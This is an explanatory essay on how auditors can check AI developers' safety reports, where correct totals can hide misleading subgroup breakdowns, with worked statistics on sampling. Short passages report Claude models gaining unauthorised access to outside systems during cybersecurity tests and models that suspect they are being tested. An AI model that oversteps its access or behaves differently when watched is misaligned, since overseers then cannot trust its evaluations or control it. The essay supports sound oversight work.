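# Auditing AI Developers' Safety Reports: Totals and Subgroup Breakdowns

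## What safety reports state and what auditors check

In a safety report, an AI developer states how safe its system is and supports the statement with figures. The most common kind is the system card, which companies often publish alongside a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers the models' abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and the safeguards around them. A risk report argues for an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, bases its judgement on numbered claims, including that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is very unlikely.

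An audit is an outsider's check of a safety report. An auditor may confirm an overall figure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused, without checking how the failures break down by type of request, product or user. A developer could then publish a false or misleading breakdown alongside a correct total. How easily it could do this depends on what the auditor set out to check.

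The developers' own employees write these reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's, resigned in October 2026, complaining in an essay that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, known as thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the readers as users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who bear the risks but have little ability to inspect the systems. They mostly have only the printed numbers, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how developers reached their results can be scant. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz noticed that some measures of harmlessness had slipped in Anthropic's November card. He suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong, but readers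 can't confirm this without the transcripts.

### The figures in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a convenient example. (The two names cover one model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for vetted customers. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both in November.) In the main test of harmful requests, Anthropic sent the model single messages in seven languages across 16 policy areas and counted the share of responses that did not help with the harm. In the multi-turn tests, a second model simulated a user who steers a longer conversation towards something harmful.

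Anthropic ran both kinds of test in two settings. One was the API, which other companies use to build on the model, with no system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation). The other was claude.ai, the consumer product, with its own system prompt.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages, all policy areas | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
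| Single messages, child safety | 99.90% (±0.15) | 99.98% (±0.05) |
| Single messages, suicide and self-harm | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Conversations, child safety | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Higher figures are better throughout. The 94.67% is an *aggregate figure*, a single number for all cases. A *subgroup* is a subset of the cases, defined by domain (such as self-harm), deployment setting (such as the API) or user group (such as people under 18). A *breakdown* gives the same measure separately for each subgroup.

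By that definition, the card has a full breakdown of the single-message test by setting but only a partial one by domain. Child safety and self-harm have their own tables, but no table gives results for all 16 policy areas or all seven languages. Anthropic says requests about illegal substances account for most of the drop from its previous model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34% on the API, but it does not report the rate for those requests.

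The *mixture* is the share of all cases that falls in each subgroup. Reports often omit it, but readers can sometimes work it out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's overall, with 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two categories account for all the blocks, then about three quarters of the older model's blocks were in cybersecurity, because that is the share at which reductions of 60% and 40% average to 55%.

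*Tolerance*, which accountants call materiality, is the largest error an auditor accepts before calling a figure wrong. It differs from the margins in the table, which express statistical uncertainty. An auditor with a tolerance of one percentage point who arrived at 94.1% would accept a reported 94.67%. That tolerance applies to the total, and the error within a single policy area can be far larger.

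### Three audit tasks

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Verifying a reported figure can mean three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest check is recomputation, in which the auditor recalculates the figure from the record-level data, meaning the individual prompts, responses and grades. This catches arithmetic errors and mislabelled columns, but it doesn't test whether the data are accurate.

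Checking the data is harder. The auditor asks whether the records are genuine and complete, and whether each has the right grade and category. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which missing records led to an undercount. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. An auditor who recounted the incidents found in that scan would also have got three. But the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident.

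The company then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the developer chose the transcripts and its own model reviewed the flagged ones.

The remaining task is to judge what researchers call construct validity, which is whether the figure measures the risk it is supposed to measure. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example from an Anthropic post on safety testing. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave a person in crisis without help. The table above contains another example. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to single messages about self-harm 99.30% of the time on the API, but behaved appropriately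 in whole conversations on the same subject 60% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable because the rubrics differ, and the 60% has a wide margin of error. Still, an auditor could recompute the 99.30% and find nothing wrong in any of the transcripts behind it without learning how the model behaves later in a conversation.

Poor validity can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic graded the single-message test conservatively, so many responses that discouraged drug use counted as failures because they included procedural detail. The test also left out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. The 5.33% failure rate for API responses therefore does not estimate how often customers receive harmful help.

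Models may also notice that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even perfect test records will not show how it behaves in real use.

An auditor can judge whether a report's argument holds together without checking it against the underlying data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the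 report. Both are outside reviews of the same report, but they support quite different degrees of confidence.

### How a breakdown can mislead

Suppose an auditor has recomputed the total and found it correct. The breakdown beneath it can still mislead in at least four ways.

Failures can be assigned to the wrong subgroup. In one of Anthropic's test cases, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Someone has to decide whether such a case belongs under illegal substances or self-harm. Moving it from one to the other improves one area's record, worsens the other's and leaves the total unchanged. An auditor who recomputes the breakdown from the labels will reproduce the error, and will notice it only by reading the cases or comparing them with a second source.

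The mixture of contexts used to test a system can be unrepresentative. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) analyses a case in which a company declares the mixture of contexts its system operates in and an auditor samples from that mixture. The company can lower the measured failure rate by overstating the share of easy contexts, without changing the system.

Fable 5.1's failure rate was 5.33% on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. A developer that declared 90% of use to be on claude.ai would report a combined rate of about 0.96%. If use were actually split evenly between the two, the true rate would be 2.90%. deVadoss proves that the discrepancy cannot exceed the share of use declared in the wrong setting, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here that limit is 0.4 times 4.86 percentage points, or 1.94 points, which equals the difference between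 the two combined rates.

A safety report can omit a subgroup or merge it with another. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI included tests dedicated to users under 18 for the first time. In the same document, OpenAI explained that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because that captures the vast majority of use, and capabilities at the highest. This choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but it leaves people who use the higher settings without a separate safety figure.

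OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, has separate sections for under-18 users and for agentic tasks, in which the model acts through tools. OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. This is one of the most striking claims about Astra, but it is only an overall figure, and the total could halve even if Astra did no better, or did worse, on some kinds of task.

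The meaning of a category can also change between reports. Anthropic's September card replaced an older set of tests on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) with a new one that covers subtler requests and counts partial help as harmful. The new score is therefore not comparable to the one in an earlier card, even though the categories have nearly the same name. Anthropic announced the change, and noted more generally that results for older models differ from those in the cards originally published for them because it had updated its tests.

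A less scrupulous developer could define the categories after seeing the results, so that none looks bad. deVadoss calls this gerrymandering subgroups. The remedy is to set the list of subgroups before the audit begins. This requires extra testing, and the smaller the smallest subgroup, the more testing is needed.

### Error, selective presentation and manipulation

None of these four patterns shows why it arose. A case may be mislabelled by mistake, for convenience or to deceive, and an auditor needs separate evidence to claim any one of these.

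*Error* requires the least proof. An auditor only has to show that correct data and the stated method give a different figure, without proving any motive. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, it corrected charts in three sections that were labelled Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the effort setting reported as the model's best on one test from maximum to high. A wrong name on a chart is a small breakdown error because it assigns results to the wrong configuration. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July also look like error. The company attributed the omission to a hurried automated search and disclosed the fourth incident itself.

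*Selective presentation* means that every published figure is true but the choice of figures misleads. To prove it, a critic has to show that the developer had the missing figure or could easily have calculated it, and that seeing it would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. The case would be strong if Anthropic had published the 94% for self-harm conversations on claude.ai and withheld the 60% on the API, but it published both. The missing table of 16 policy areas is harder to assess. Anthropic must have the data, since it traced the drop to illegal substances, but no outsider can tell whether the missing rates would change anyone's view, so the charge is neither proved nor refuted.

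*Manipulation* is the deliberate misstatement or rearrangement of figures. Proving it requires evidence of what somebody knew, such as an original record that differs from the altered one, an internal message, or testimony. If failures are repeatedly assigned to whichever category has no published figure, an auditor should investigate why, but a badly written labelling rule could produce the same pattern.

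Auditors of AI developers are not yet well placed to find such evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level, and they could rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. If a current audit finds no manipulation, that is weak evidence that there was none.

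Mathematics can establish which breakdowns are compatible with a confirmed total and how many cases it takes to test a subgroup, but not how often developers publish misleading breakdowns. Simulations, including the five in deVadoss's paper, which use only synthetic data, can show that an audit design works when its assumptions hold.

Outside reviews are the most direct evidence about AI developers, but they are few and depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto or redact the October review, although it redacted nothing. Online platforms and makers of automated cars also publish breakdowns, which researchers can sometimes compare with independent records. A mismatch shows that a breakdown is wrong or that the two sources define a category differently, but it rarely shows intent. The best evidence of intent comes from cases involving company accounts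 and official statistics, where investigators have sometimes obtained documents and testimony. Those cases can show how people manipulate a breakdown when they have a reason to, but not that any AI developer has done so.

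## What a correct total leaves undetermined

Suppose a developer's system handled 100,000 conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them went wrong. Adults accounted for 90,000 ordinary chats and 8,000 agent tasks, and the remaining 2,000 conversations were with minors. The developer publishes a false breakdown in which the system fails at the same rate in all three subgroups.

| Subgroup | Conversations | True failures | True rate | Reported failures | Reported rate |
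|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chat | 90,000 | 540 | 0.6% | 900 | 1% |
| Agent tasks | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 80 | 1% |
| Minors | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 20 | 1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |

An auditor who counts the failures will get 1,000, as reported, and the published breakdown also adds up to 1,000. But the true failure rate for minors is 15 times the published rate.

### How many breakdowns fit one total

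From the total, the auditor learns only that the three failure counts add up to 1,000. Any two of the counts determine the third, so the total leaves two undetermined, or K − 1 when there are K subgroups. In this example, there are 501,501 ways to divide the 1,000 failures among the three subgroups, and all of them are possible because every subgroup has more than 1,000 conversations.

A correct total still limits how many failures each subgroup can have. If F of N conversations are failures and a subgroup contains n conversations, that subgroup can have at most min(n, F) failures, because it can't have more failures than it has conversations or more than there are altogether. The other N − n conversations can contain at most N − n failures. Any beyond that must be in the subgroup, so its minimum is max(0, F − (N − n)).

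| Subgroup | Fewest failures | Most failures | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chat | 0 | 1,000 | 0% to 1.11% |
| Agent tasks | 0 | 1,000 | 0% to 12.5% |
| Minors | 0 | 1,000 | 0% to 50% |

Statisticians call these limits the simple Fréchet bounds. *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (Uhler and Richards, 2017) uses a table of 34 children whose fathers worked with lead at a battery factory. The fathers of 25 children had poor hygiene and the fathers of 19 had high exposure to lead, so at least 10 children had a father with both. The actual number was 13. The minimum is informative here because both totals are large compared with 34. When failures are rare, the minimum is usually zero. In the invented example, the total would guarantee at least one failure on adult chat only if more than 10% of all conversations failed.

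The maximum is more useful, at least for large subgroups. If a subgroup has more conversations than there are failures overall, its highest possible failure rate is the overall rate divided by its share of conversations. For adult chat that is 1% divided by 0.9, or 1.11%, so a correct total is quite a good guarantee that the rate is low. For minors it is 1% divided by 0.02, or 50%. If a subgroup has less than 1% of the conversations, every conversation in it could be a failure.

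*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) finds that language models whose overall accuracy is within five percentage points of each other can have quite different results by category. It measures the difference by averaging the gaps between two models' scores across categories. By the same measure, the true and reported breakdowns in the invented example are 5.1 points apart, although their totals are identical. The benchmark scores measure accuracy rather than safety, and nobody had falsified them, but they show that real models with similar totals can have very different breakdowns.

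### What a tolerance can hide

Now suppose the total need not be exact, and the auditor accepts an error of up to 50 failures, which is 5% of the true 1,000. The developer reports adult chat and agent tasks truthfully but leaves out 50 of the minors' 300 failures. The auditor accepts the reported total of 950, and the minors' failure rate appears as 12.5% instead of 15%.

Omitting the same 50 failures from adult chat would have lowered its rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The amount of a subgroup's failure rate that a tolerance can hide is the tolerance times the overall rate, divided by the subgroup's share of conversations. For minors, that is 5% of 1%, divided by 0.02, or 2.5 percentage points. If the minors' true rate had been 2.5%, the developer could have reported no failures in conversations with minors and still kept the total within the tolerance.

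A stricter tolerance on the total doesn't help much by itself. Even with a tolerance of zero, the minors' rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. Tolerance matters more when an auditor checks all the subgroups but one and gets the last by subtraction, because that last subgroup absorbs the whole error in the total. It is therefore better to count the failures among minors and in agent tasks directly and leave adult chat as the remainder, where 50 failures make little difference.

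### When the mixture changes

The overall rate also depends on each subgroup's share of conversations. It is the sum of each subgroup's rate multiplied by that share. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) calls this the accounting identity. In the example, 0.90 × 0.6% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 15% = 1%.

If the minors' share rises from 2% to 6% and adult chat falls from 90% to 86%, the overall rate rises to 1.576%, even though the system has become no worse for anyone.

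For such shifts, deVadoss proved that the overall rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the mixtures (the share of use that moved, here 4%) times the spread of the subgroup rates (here 15% minus 0.6%, or 14.4 percentage points). In the example, that limit is 0.576 points, which is exactly how much the rate rose.

The proof starts with the changes in share, which add up to zero because whatever share one subgroup gains, others lose. Subtracting the same constant from every failure rate therefore doesn't change the shift. Subtracting 7.8%, the midpoint between the lowest and highest rates, leaves every rate within 7.2 points of zero. The absolute changes in share add up to 8%, twice the total variation distance, so the shift can't exceed 8% of 7.2 points, which is again 0.576 points.

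The shift always equals the limit when there are only two subgroups. With three or more, it reaches the limit only if use moves between the subgroups with the lowest and highest rates. If 4% of use had moved from adult chat to agent tasks instead, the overall rate would have risen by 0.056 points, about a tenth of the limit.

The limit is also valid only if the subgroup rates are true. A reader who trusted the false breakdown would see three rates of 1%, calculate a spread of zero and conclude that the mixture makes no difference.

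Benchmark scores depend on spread in the same way. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models from five families performed across the subdomains of 19 language-model benchmarks. Removing questions from overrepresented subdomains substantially changed the overall scores on benchmarks where performance had been uneven, while scores on the others stayed comparatively stable.

What people use AI models for changes quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage. If the failure rates for work and other messages differed by one percentage point, that change alone would move the overall rate by at least 0.17 points. In its March report on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai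 conversations by February, partly because coding had moved to the API. According to the trade publication PPC Land, which covered the same report, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. These are shares of use rather than failure rates, so they don't show how far any safety figure moved, but they are a good reason to distrust comparisons between totals from different months.

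### When every subgroup gets worse and the total improves

A large enough change in the mix of subgroups can reverse the direction of a comparison. In the next month of the hypothetical developer's data, the system gets worse for all three subgroups, but the total improves because most of the minors leave.

| Subgroup | Conversations, month 1 | True rate, month 1 | Conversations, month 2 | Failures, month 2 | True rate, month 2 |
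|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chat | 90,000 | 0.6% | 92,000 | 644 | 0.7% |
| Agent tasks | 8,000 | 2% | 7,500 | 180 | 2.4% |
| Minors | 2,000 | 15% | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 914 | 0.914% |

This is Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician E. H. Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, although others had described the effect half a century earlier. The developer could truthfully announce that failures had fallen by nearly 9%, but not that the system had become safer, because each kind of user now faces a higher risk. Publishing the total while withholding the breakdown would be selective presentation.

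Holding the mixture fixed makes the deterioration visible again. Applying the second month's rates to the first month's mixture gives an overall rate of 1.182%. If a developer published this adjusted figure beside the raw one, readers could see how much of a change came from the system and how much from its users.

Simpson's paradox appeared in early Covid-19 data. In *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020) compared confirmed cases in China up to 17 February 2020 with those in Italy up to 9 March. Italy's fatality rate was no higher than China's in any age group, yet its overall rate was 4.4%, compared with 2.3% in China. About 60% of the Italian cases were people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of the Chinese cases. Applying Italy's rate for each age group to China's mix of ages gives an overall rate of about 1.5%, below China's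 2.3%.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues followed the Italian data over time and found that Italy lost that advantage. From mid-March, it did worse than China even after adjustment for age. They also warn that the two countries may have tested different kinds of people, which would affect both the mixture and the rates. AI developers face a similar problem because the conversations they choose to review may differ from the ones they don't.

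According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a reversal can't occur if both periods have the same mixture of subgroups, or if the lowest subgroup rate in one period is above the highest in the other. A reader who has only the totals can't check either condition.

Researchers have found a milder version in language models, where pooling the data hid a harm without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute made it less fair about others. The results pooled across all contexts showed no such harm, so an honest analyst who looked only at them would have missed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

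These formulas don't show how often developers exploit the fact that many breakdowns fit the same total. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That figure isn't an estimate for safety reports, because a developer doesn't draw its table at random and may be able to try many ways of dividing the cases before choosing one to publish. The 501,501 breakdowns in the example aren't equally likely either.

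### Which extra figures narrow the range

Group sizes are the simplest addition, and a reader needs them to calculate any of the limits above. They also make a false breakdown harder to produce. The invented developer could cut the minors' failures from 300 to 20 by relabelling 280 failed conversations as adult chat, but that would leave only 1,720 conversations with minors. An auditor with an independent count of minors' use would notice the gap. To hide it, the developer would also have to relabel 280 successful adult conversations as conversations with minors.

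A cross-tabulation, which divides the cases by two attributes at once, can narrow the possible subgroup counts much further. Suppose 2,000 of the conversations took place in a school app, 1,900 with minors and 100 with teachers, and the developer reports 290 failures in the app. Even if every conversation with a teacher failed, at least 190 of the failures must have involved minors. The remaining 100 conversations with minors took place outside the app and could add between 0 and 100 failures. The minors' total is therefore between 190 and 390, which puts their failure rate between 9.5% and 19.5%. The auditor can tell that the reported count of 20 is impossible without reading any of the conversations.

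This works because nearly everyone in the app is a minor. If minors had accounted for only half of its conversations, all 290 failures could have involved teachers, and the minimum for minors would again be zero. Figures for a product or customer that serves mostly one subgroup are therefore much more useful to an auditor than figures for a mixed one.

Breaking results down by each attribute separately can miss disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that gives a positive label to black men and white women but not to white men or black women. If the four groups are the same size, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive label, so neither the breakdown by race nor the one by sex shows the disparity.

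The invented developer could have the same problem among its 2,000 conversations with minors. Suppose they divide equally between English and other languages, and between a phone app and a website, with 500 conversations in each combination. Each language group and each product has 150 failures, so every published rate is 15%. But the English conversations on the app could have from 0 to 150 failures, a rate of 0% to 30%.

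*The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (Teuscher, 2022) shows why correct totals can leave the subgroup figures undetermined. A table with three attributes of two values each has eight cells, and publishing all the totals for single attributes and pairs of attributes leaves exactly one number free. Here the attributes are language, product and whether the conversation failed, so also publishing the number of failures in English on the app would determine every other cell. For larger tables, Teuscher uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the highest and lowest value each cell can take. An auditor could use the same method to find which additional figure would narrow these ranges most.

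Data from earlier periods can help the reader recover the subgroup rates if the mixture has changed. Suppose the developer publishes only its total and its mixture for three months. The first month has the original mixture. In the second, 4% of use has moved from adult chat to minors, and in the third, 4% has instead moved from adult chat to agent tasks. The totals are 1%, 1.576% and 1.056%. If the subgroup rates stayed constant, the first shift implies that the failure rate is 14.4 points higher for minors than for adults in chat, and the second that it is 1.4 points higher for agent tasks. Putting these differences into the accounting identity gives the true rates of 0.6% for adult chat, 2% for agent tasks and 15% for minors.

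However, the rates may not have stayed constant. The developer might have changed its model or its filters between months, for instance. Estimating subgroup rates from totals is called ecological inference, and Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate how it goes wrong with the 1968 US presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, but only 0.3% of Black voters surveyed across the former Confederate states said they had supported him. White voters were more likely to support him where more Black people lived. Someone who assumed that each group's rate was the same in every county might wrongly conclude from the county totals that Black voters supported Wallace.

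Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested several estimation methods on data where the true answer was known. All of them overestimated how far voting divided along racial lines and underestimated how many people split their vote between parties. An auditor who estimates 15% from three months of totals has good reason to ask for the minors' records but does not yet have proof that the reported 1% is false.

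Analysts can avoid assuming constant rates, but the answer may then be too vague to use. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the gap in Covid-19 vaccination between Republicans and other US voters from the vaccination rate and the Republican share of the vote in each of 3,115 counties. From these figures alone, the Republican rate could have been anywhere from 77.4 points lower to 52.8 points higher, so they could not tell which group had the higher rate.

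Elzayn and colleagues then assumed that if Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than their neighbours, people of either party would also be less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties, and that if Republicans were more likely to be vaccinated, people in those counties would be too. This narrowed the possible gap to between 5.5 and 47.9 points, with Republicans lower. To support the assumption, they linked health and voter records for about 1.3 million people and found that both differences ran in the same direction. The linked records may not represent the whole country, but they only had to show the direction of each difference, not its size. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly use a sample of individual conversations to check whether minors fare worse than adults before trying to estimate by how much.

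## What it costs to check each subgroup

A sample large enough to measure the overall failure rate well can include too few conversations from a small subgroup to measure that subgroup's rate. If 2% of conversations are with minors, a random sample of 400 will include about eight of them. If all eight went well, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 31% for minors at 95% confidence, because even at a 31% failure rate, all eight would go well about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). If all 400 conversations went well, the same calculation would rule out any overall rate above about 0.75%.

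### How a failing subgroup gets through

In the fourth study in *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss calculated how often an audit would pass a system with one bad subgroup. The system fails 15% of the time for that subgroup and 2% of the time for everyone else, and the maximum allowed overall failure rate is 5%. The auditor passes the system only if the sample shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the overall rate is no higher than 5%. In a sample of 400, that means at most 11 failures.

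| Subgroup's share of traffic | True overall failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases | Chance of passing, 1,600 cases | Random sample needed to check the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 2.26% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 62.8% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 1,560 |

A system that failed 2% of the time for everyone would pass the smaller audit about 89% of the time, so a subgroup that fails 15% of the time but has only 1% of the traffic hardly changes the odds of passing. A larger sample makes a pass more likely, because the overall failure rate is under the 5% limit. If the subgroup's share of the traffic is m, the overall rate is 2% × (1 − m) + 15% × m, which is below 5% whenever m is less than 3/13, or about 23%. At a share of 20%, the system still usually fails the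 audit, because its overall rate of 4.6% is too close to 5% for either sample size to reliably show it is under the limit.

To check the subgroup itself, deVadoss looked for the smallest sample in which a subgroup with an acceptable failure rate of 2% would pass the check at least 80% of the time. That sample is 312 cases, with up to eight failures allowed. A subgroup with a 15% failure rate would produce about 47 failures and have practically no chance of passing. The last column of the table is 312 divided by the subgroup's share, which gives the average number of random cases needed to collect 312 from the subgroup.

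At this confidence, an auditor needs at least 72 cases to show that the failure rate is below 5%, even if none of them fail. A subgroup that makes up 10% of cases contributes only about 40 to a sample of 400. Eight cases are also too few to show that a subgroup's rate is below 5%, but three failures among them would be a strong warning, because a subgroup with a rate of exactly 5% would produce three or more less than 1% of the time. deVadoss therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the overall audit is no evidence at all about the subgroup. Still, the auditor can't count on this warning, because a subgroup with a 15% failure rate would produce it only about one time in ten.

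Like deVadoss's other studies, this one is synthetic, and it assumes that every case has the right grade. The 15% is not an estimate of how badly real systems treat anyone.

### Finding the subgroup first

Under deVadoss's rule, halving a subgroup's share of traffic doubles the size of the audit. This holds if the auditor must sample all traffic at random and learns only afterwards who belongs to the subgroup. If the developer's records already identify the members, the auditor can draw a *stratified sample*, choosing how many cases to take from each subgroup. About 312 cases from a subgroup are then enough, whether it has 1% of the traffic or 20%. deVadoss divides by the smallest subgroup's share for stratified audits too, but that is right only if finding the members takes most of the effort.

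*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) simulated random and stratified audits for a subgroup with 2% of the population, a failure limit of 10% and a true failure rate of 4%. A random audit of 500 cases included about ten from the subgroup and never cleared it. A random audit of 2,500 cases cleared it 9% of the time. A stratified audit of 500 cases, with 250 reserved for the subgroup, cleared it 96.9% of the time. Mahato and Dhungana registered the simulation's design before running it. They note that the stratified figures leave out the work of finding subgroup members, and that collecting 500 members of a 2% group may mean screening about 25,000 records.

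Screening can be much cheaper than review. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes two-phase sampling, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1938. The researcher first collects cheap information on a large sample, then uses it to choose a smaller sample for the expensive measurement. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of conversations, an auditor might look up the account holder's age for 31,200 conversations and read only the 312 in the subgroup. At invented prices of one cent per lookup and five dollars per careful review, the audit would cost $1,872, compared with $156,000 for reviewing all 31,200.

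This works less well for a subgroup such as conversations about self-harm, where someone has to read the text to know whether it belongs. An automated classifier could do the screening, but any conversation it missed could not enter the sample, and those may be the subtle ones that the model also handles badly. The auditor would need a second sample from the conversations the classifier rejected. Few of those belong to the subgroup, so the work again grows in inverse proportion to the subgroup's share.

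The auditor mostly needs more cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and tested how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap between two groups. Additional queries and computing power helped more than access to the classifiers' internals. That access mattered most in a different task, detecting whether a developer had substituted the response to another input. These classifiers were far simpler than a language model, so the result is only a rough guide to what an auditor should ask an AI developer for.

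### A worked audit plan

The hypothetical developer from the previous section had true failure rates of 0.6% in 90,000 adult chats, 2% in 8,000 agent tasks and 15% in 2,000 conversations with minors. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether each rate is below 5%.

The auditor first lists the three subgroups and decides how much risk of *false certification* to accept. False certification means passing a system or subgroup whose true failure rate is above the limit. At deVadoss's confidence level, each separate test has up to a 2.5% chance of passing a subgroup that is right at the limit. The chance of at least one such mistake can reach 7.5% across three tests, and would be about 92% across 100 independent tests.

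The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Each of the three subgroups is then allowed a 0.83% risk, and the sample needed from each rises from 312 cases to 405, with at most ten failures allowed. With 100 subgroups, each would need 750 cases. The correction therefore adds fairly few cases per subgroup. Most of the increase in the total, from 1,215 cases to 75,000, comes from having more subgroups to sample.

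The auditor could divide the 1,215 cases in other ways. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns human checks of AI answers, compares equal allocation with two alternatives. Proportional allocation samples each subgroup in proportion to its size, while Neyman allocation gives more cases to subgroups that are large or have variable results. The three methods give the following results for the invented developer.

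| | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chat | 1,094 | 961 | 405 |
| Agent tasks | 97 | 155 | 405 |
| Minors | 24 | 99 | 405 |
| Standard error of the overall rate, in percentage points | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise total but would leave the auditor with only 99 conversations with minors. Equal allocation makes the total slightly less precise but gives a usable answer for every subgroup. Neyman allocation also requires knowing in advance how much each subgroup's results vary. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmark scores, allows auditors to estimate this from a pilot sample, provided they fix the allocation before seeing the final results.

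With 405 cases from each subgroup, the auditor should find about two failures in adult chat, eight in agent tasks and 61 in conversations with minors. If the developer's published rate of 1% for minors were true, the auditor would find about four failures in those conversations. The minors' subgroup therefore fails the test, and the auditor rejects the false breakdown.

The auditor can estimate the total failure rate by weighting each subgroup's rate by its true share of conversations, as *CleanScore* recommends, which gives about 1%. Pooling the three samples would overstate the rate at about 5.9%, because minors make up a third of the sample but only 2% of conversations.

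The plan would often fail an honest developer. If all three subgroups had an acceptable rate of 2%, each would pass about 81% of the time, but all three would pass together only 53% of the time. Taking 537 cases from each subgroup and allowing 15 failures in each would raise the chance that all three pass to 79%. An auditor should therefore record a failed test as "not shown to be below the limit", and claim a violation only if the results show that the rate is above the limit. Mahato and Dhungana make the same distinction. They also replace Bonferroni with Holm's procedure, which tests the strongest result against the strictest standard and relaxes the standard slightly after each pass. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never passes fewer subgroups.

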